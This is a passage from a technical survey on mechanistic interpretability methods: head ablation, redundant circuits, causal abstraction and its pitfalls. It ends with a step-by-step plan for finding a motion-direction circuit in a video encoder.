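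Xu (2026) measured a case of the first kind in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu trained a small language model on simple stories and on a retrieval task, in which the model must recall a secret code given earlier in the text. Four of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out because their outputs began to vary much more across examples as the model learned the task. Xu then set heads in this layer to zero.

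| Heads removed | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four heads one at a time lowers accuracy by a total of 0.37, but removing them together lowers it by 0.69. Almost half of the joint effect therefore does not appear in the single-head results. A researcher who kept only heads with a large individual effect would probably have stopped at head 15.

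Removing the four heads also damages retrieval nearly as much as removing the whole layer, and the model still handles ordinary text well without them. When the model has to give the code, they direct between 14% and 27% of their attention to the place where the code first appeared. No other head in the layer directs more than about 6% there. This is good evidence that the four heads retrieve the code, although Xu's procedure doesn't test whether they could do so without the other heads.

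Xu trained the same model from six random starting points, and the selection method chose different heads each time. In one of the other models, it chose four heads in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the four first-layer heads it had chosen in the original model but not in this one lowered accuracy to 0.251, so the method apparently missed another important group. The random control for this model removed heads only from the last two layers, so we don't know whether removing any four first-layer heads would have lowered accuracy as much.

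### Two circuits for one behaviour

If either of two heads can do a job alone, each is a sufficient circuit, and a search that stops at the first one will miss the other. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) looked for this problem in Mamba-2, a language model that replaces attention with a running memory. Each of its heads has a gate that controls how strongly a token changes the memory.

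One set contained heads whose gates responded to the marker at the start of a text but not to other boundaries, such as line breaks. A second set of equal size contained the heads with the highest gate activation. In the larger model, each set had 254 heads, about 5% of the total, and the sets shared 13, about as many as two random sets of this size would share.

The table shows how much more the model's loss rose, in nats, when the researchers silenced these heads than when they silenced equally many random ones. A negative number means the random heads mattered more.

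| Model and predicted tokens | All of set A | All of set B | Only in A | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets matter in every row, but the heads they share could explain some of the effect. The last two columns leave out the shared heads, and the remaining heads on both sides matter more than random ones only in the bottom row. That row is the best evidence for two separate groups. Each of the other rows supports a weaker conclusion, that at least one selection rule missed heads that matter.

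The gates were also a poor guide to how the heads work. Altering the input-dependent part of the gate signal in set A changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The selection rule found important heads using a signal that has little effect on the predictions.

Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting heads a second time by a different rule, then ablating the heads unique to each selection. This takes two extra ablation runs. If both groups matter, the researcher has found a circuit but cannot call it the only one.

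### A circuit that compares early and late frames

One of the most complete accounts of a temporal circuit comes from Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*. Their transformer receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person over 256 frames and predicts the resulting radar signal. The frequency of that signal shifts in proportion to the person's speed towards or away from the radar:

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

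The input contains positions but no speeds, so the model has to compare positions at different times. Chen and colleagues scaled the motion towards the radar up or down, or reversed it, and scored how closely the predicted frequency followed the law. The intact model scored 0.988 out of 1.

To test sufficiency, they ran the original motion but replaced the chosen components' outputs with those from the altered motion. To test necessity, they replaced the outputs of all the other components instead. Replacing outputs avoids zeroing most of the network, which could break it for unrelated reasons.

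The smallest circuit Chen and colleagues report consists of one MLP and two attention heads, out of the model's 18 components. All three are in the part of the model that compares frames. On average, one head attends mostly to the earliest frames and the other to the latest. They suggest the two heads supply the start and end points of a comparison.

When only these three components received the altered motion, the score was 0.50. A model that ignored the change in speed would score about −2.2 if the tested speeds were evenly spaced, so the three components close about 85% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score of 1. When every component except these three received the altered motion, the score was −0.90, so the others also transmit part of the change. A larger circuit of nine components scored 0.90.

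Linear probes on single heads would have missed this circuit. The best single-head probe explained 21% of the variance in speed, and the probes on the early and late heads explained 15% and 7%, respectively. A probe on all seven heads of the nine-component circuit explained 76%. That probe might have subtracted the positions itself, so the MLP's output is better evidence that the model subtracts them. A probe on that output explained 56% of the variance, but almost none after the researchers replaced the attention output with its average.

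However, the heads probably do more than deliver two positions for the MLP to subtract. If that were their only role, the altered speed should act mainly through the values they carry. But copying only the seven heads' attention patterns from the altered run gave a score of 0.64, while copying only their values gave −0.32. Chen and colleagues propose that the heads set the gap between the compared frames according to the speed. This is plausible, and one could test it by fixing the gap and checking whether errors grow at the speeds that need a different one.

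The account also made some correct predictions. Chen and colleagues tested the model on random walks, a kind of motion absent from training. Sideways motion, which shouldn't affect the frequency, had little effect on either the model or the nine-component circuit. But the circuit followed the law less closely when the motion was reversed, and the researchers suspect that components outside it handle the reversal. That would be a serious gap in a claim about direction in time.

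Their search could also miss heads that can substitute for each other. It adds the component that most improves sufficiency, then discards any new component that isn't needed for sufficiency. Given two interchangeable heads, it would keep one, and the necessity test would then fail because the other can perform the same function. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best small circuit. With 18 components there are only 816 possible sets of three, so one could test them all.

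### Can any algorithm be fitted to any network?

An explanation of what a circuit computes is a proposed algorithm, and causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. It matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network and requires that changing either one has the same effect on the output. Suppose the proposed algorithm compares an early door angle with a late one. If we take the part of the network that represents the early angle and replace its activations with those from another clip, the model should answer as if the door had started at the other clip's early angle.

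The matching part can also be a single coordinate in a transformed version of a layer's vector. Researchers often train a map that translates the vector into new coordinates, swap one coordinate between two inputs, translate back, and measure how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. Passing is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. One condition is that different inputs always produce different vectors. The vector then identifies the input, so a complex enough map, like an overly powerful probe, can itself compute what the algorithm would answer and move the vector to a point where the network gives that answer.

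One demonstration of the problem used language models with random weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. They can't do this task, but with a complex map, the results of the swaps matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time.

One reply is that such a map should fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that it did when test sentences used names absent from training. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives real control over the output. They argue that a good explanation must also predict the system's behavior in new situations, which a contrived map is unlikely to do.

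I find this reply convincing, but it requires a demanding test. The maps did work on held-out sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary train-test split would not have exposed them.

Another response is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely as training progressed. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too.

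Suppose a layer holds a number $d$, which is 1 for a closing door and −1 for an opening one, and no later component reads it. Another number $r$ makes the model answer "indoors" when positive and "outdoors" when negative, and $r = 0.5$ in all our clips. A linear map can replace $d$ and $r$ with the coordinates $d + r$ and $d - r$, which are 1.5 and 0.5 for a closing door. If we replace the first coordinate with its value for an opening door, −0.5, and convert back, we get $r = -0.5$. The model now answers "outdoors", as if it had used the door's direction to decide whether the scene is indoors.

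Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using a plausible algorithm for addition with carrying. Swaps along a fitted direction changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm. But removing the two-dimensional space found with the map lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that ordinary addition hardly depends on this space.

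Patching whole heads avoids the problem of a fitted map, but the choice of heads can still overfit because there are so many possible sets. An explanation can also be right for only some inputs. In an example from *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), swaps at one location agreed with the proposed algorithm about 78% of the time. Grouping the inputs by whether swaps between them behaved as predicted revealed a subset on which a feature that tracked only one branch of the computation looked like the final answer. A door circuit might work only when the camera stands still, and an average score would not show this.

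### A study plan for a 24-layer video encoder

Suppose a researcher has an encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads each, and a probe on its averaged output distinguishes doors closing from doors opening. Because the encoder only produces vectors, the researcher must first decide what counts as a change in its output.

The best choice is usually the encoder's own training task. V-JEPA and VideoMAE, for example, learned to fill in hidden parts of a video. The researcher can take clips in which a door moves from open to shut, hide everything after the halfway point, and let the model predict the rest. In the reversed clip, the door reaches the same halfway position from the other side. The last visible frame is therefore the same, and only the earlier frames show which way the door is moving. A suitable outcome is

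$$m = \text{error against the reversed ending} - \text{error against the true ending}$$

where the reversed ending shows the door opening again. If $m$ is clearly positive, the model anticipates the right direction. If it is near zero in the intact model, there is no sign that the model uses the direction for this task, and there is nothing for a circuit to explain.

If the part of the model that made predictions during training is unavailable, the researcher can measure each intervention's effect using a language model trained to work with the encoder. Any circuit claim then applies to the combined system. As a last resort, the researcher can use the probe itself, testing it both fixed and retrained after each intervention. This can show which heads make the direction decodable, but not that the model uses it.

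The encoder has 384 heads, so ablating each one on 200 clips takes 76,800 runs. At a tenth of a second per run, that is about two hours. Testing every pair is much harder. There are

$$\frac{384 \times 383}{2} = 73{,}536$$

pairs, which would take 17 days. The researcher should therefore narrow the search by layer first. If four layers matter, they contain 64 heads and 2,016 pairs, and testing all those pairs takes about 11 hours. The pairs are worth testing because interchangeable heads may show no effect alone. The single-head run should still cover all 384 heads, in case an important one lies outside the chosen layers.

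Suppose this leaves eight heads. The table lists the experiments in order and, for each one, a result that would count against the circuit claim.

| Stage | Experiment | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Block attention between frames in four neighbouring layers at a time, then in all layers. As a control, block equally many connections within frames. | Even the full block lowers $m$ no more than the control does. |
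| Heads | Replace heads with their average output. Select them on half the clips and test them on the other half. | The selected heads matter no more than random heads from the same layers, or affect predictions of the door's colour just as much. |
| Links | Use path patching between the eight heads, which form at most 28 pairs. | The links that the account requires have no effect on $m$. |
| Sufficiency | Run the forward clip, but give the eight heads their outputs from the reversed clip. | $m$ moves no further towards its value on the reversed clip than it does with random sets of eight from the same layers. |
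| Necessity | Give the reversed outputs to everything except the eight heads. | $m$ changes as much as if the whole clip were reversed. |
| Prediction | Write down what should happen on new clips, then run them. | The heads still matter, but not in the way the account predicts. |

Some negative results call for a wider search. If blocking four adjacent layers at a time has no effect but blocking all 24 does, several groups of layers may be able to do the same work, and the researcher should try blocking more layers at once. If the eight heads pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test, there is probably a second route to the same prediction. In that case the eight heads are not the only circuit, although they may be one of several.

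Eight heads have 256 subsets, so the researcher can run the sufficiency test on all of them in about an hour and a half. This would show whether fewer heads are enough and whether different subsets do equally well. To look for alternatives outside the eight, the researcher can select another set by a different rule, such as how much each head attends to other frames, and ablate the heads unique to each set.

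A proposed circuit should make predictions specific enough to fail. Suppose one head is thought to supply the door's early angle, another its angle at the halfway point, and an MLP to compare them. The researcher could run the model on a clip in which the door starts open, but replace the first head's output with its output from a clip in which the door starts shut. The model should then predict that the door will keep opening. The same swap should work for drawers and sliding doors if the explanation is meant to cover them. If ablating the head hurts the model's predictions but this swap doesn't reverse them, the head is important but the explanation of what it does is wrong.
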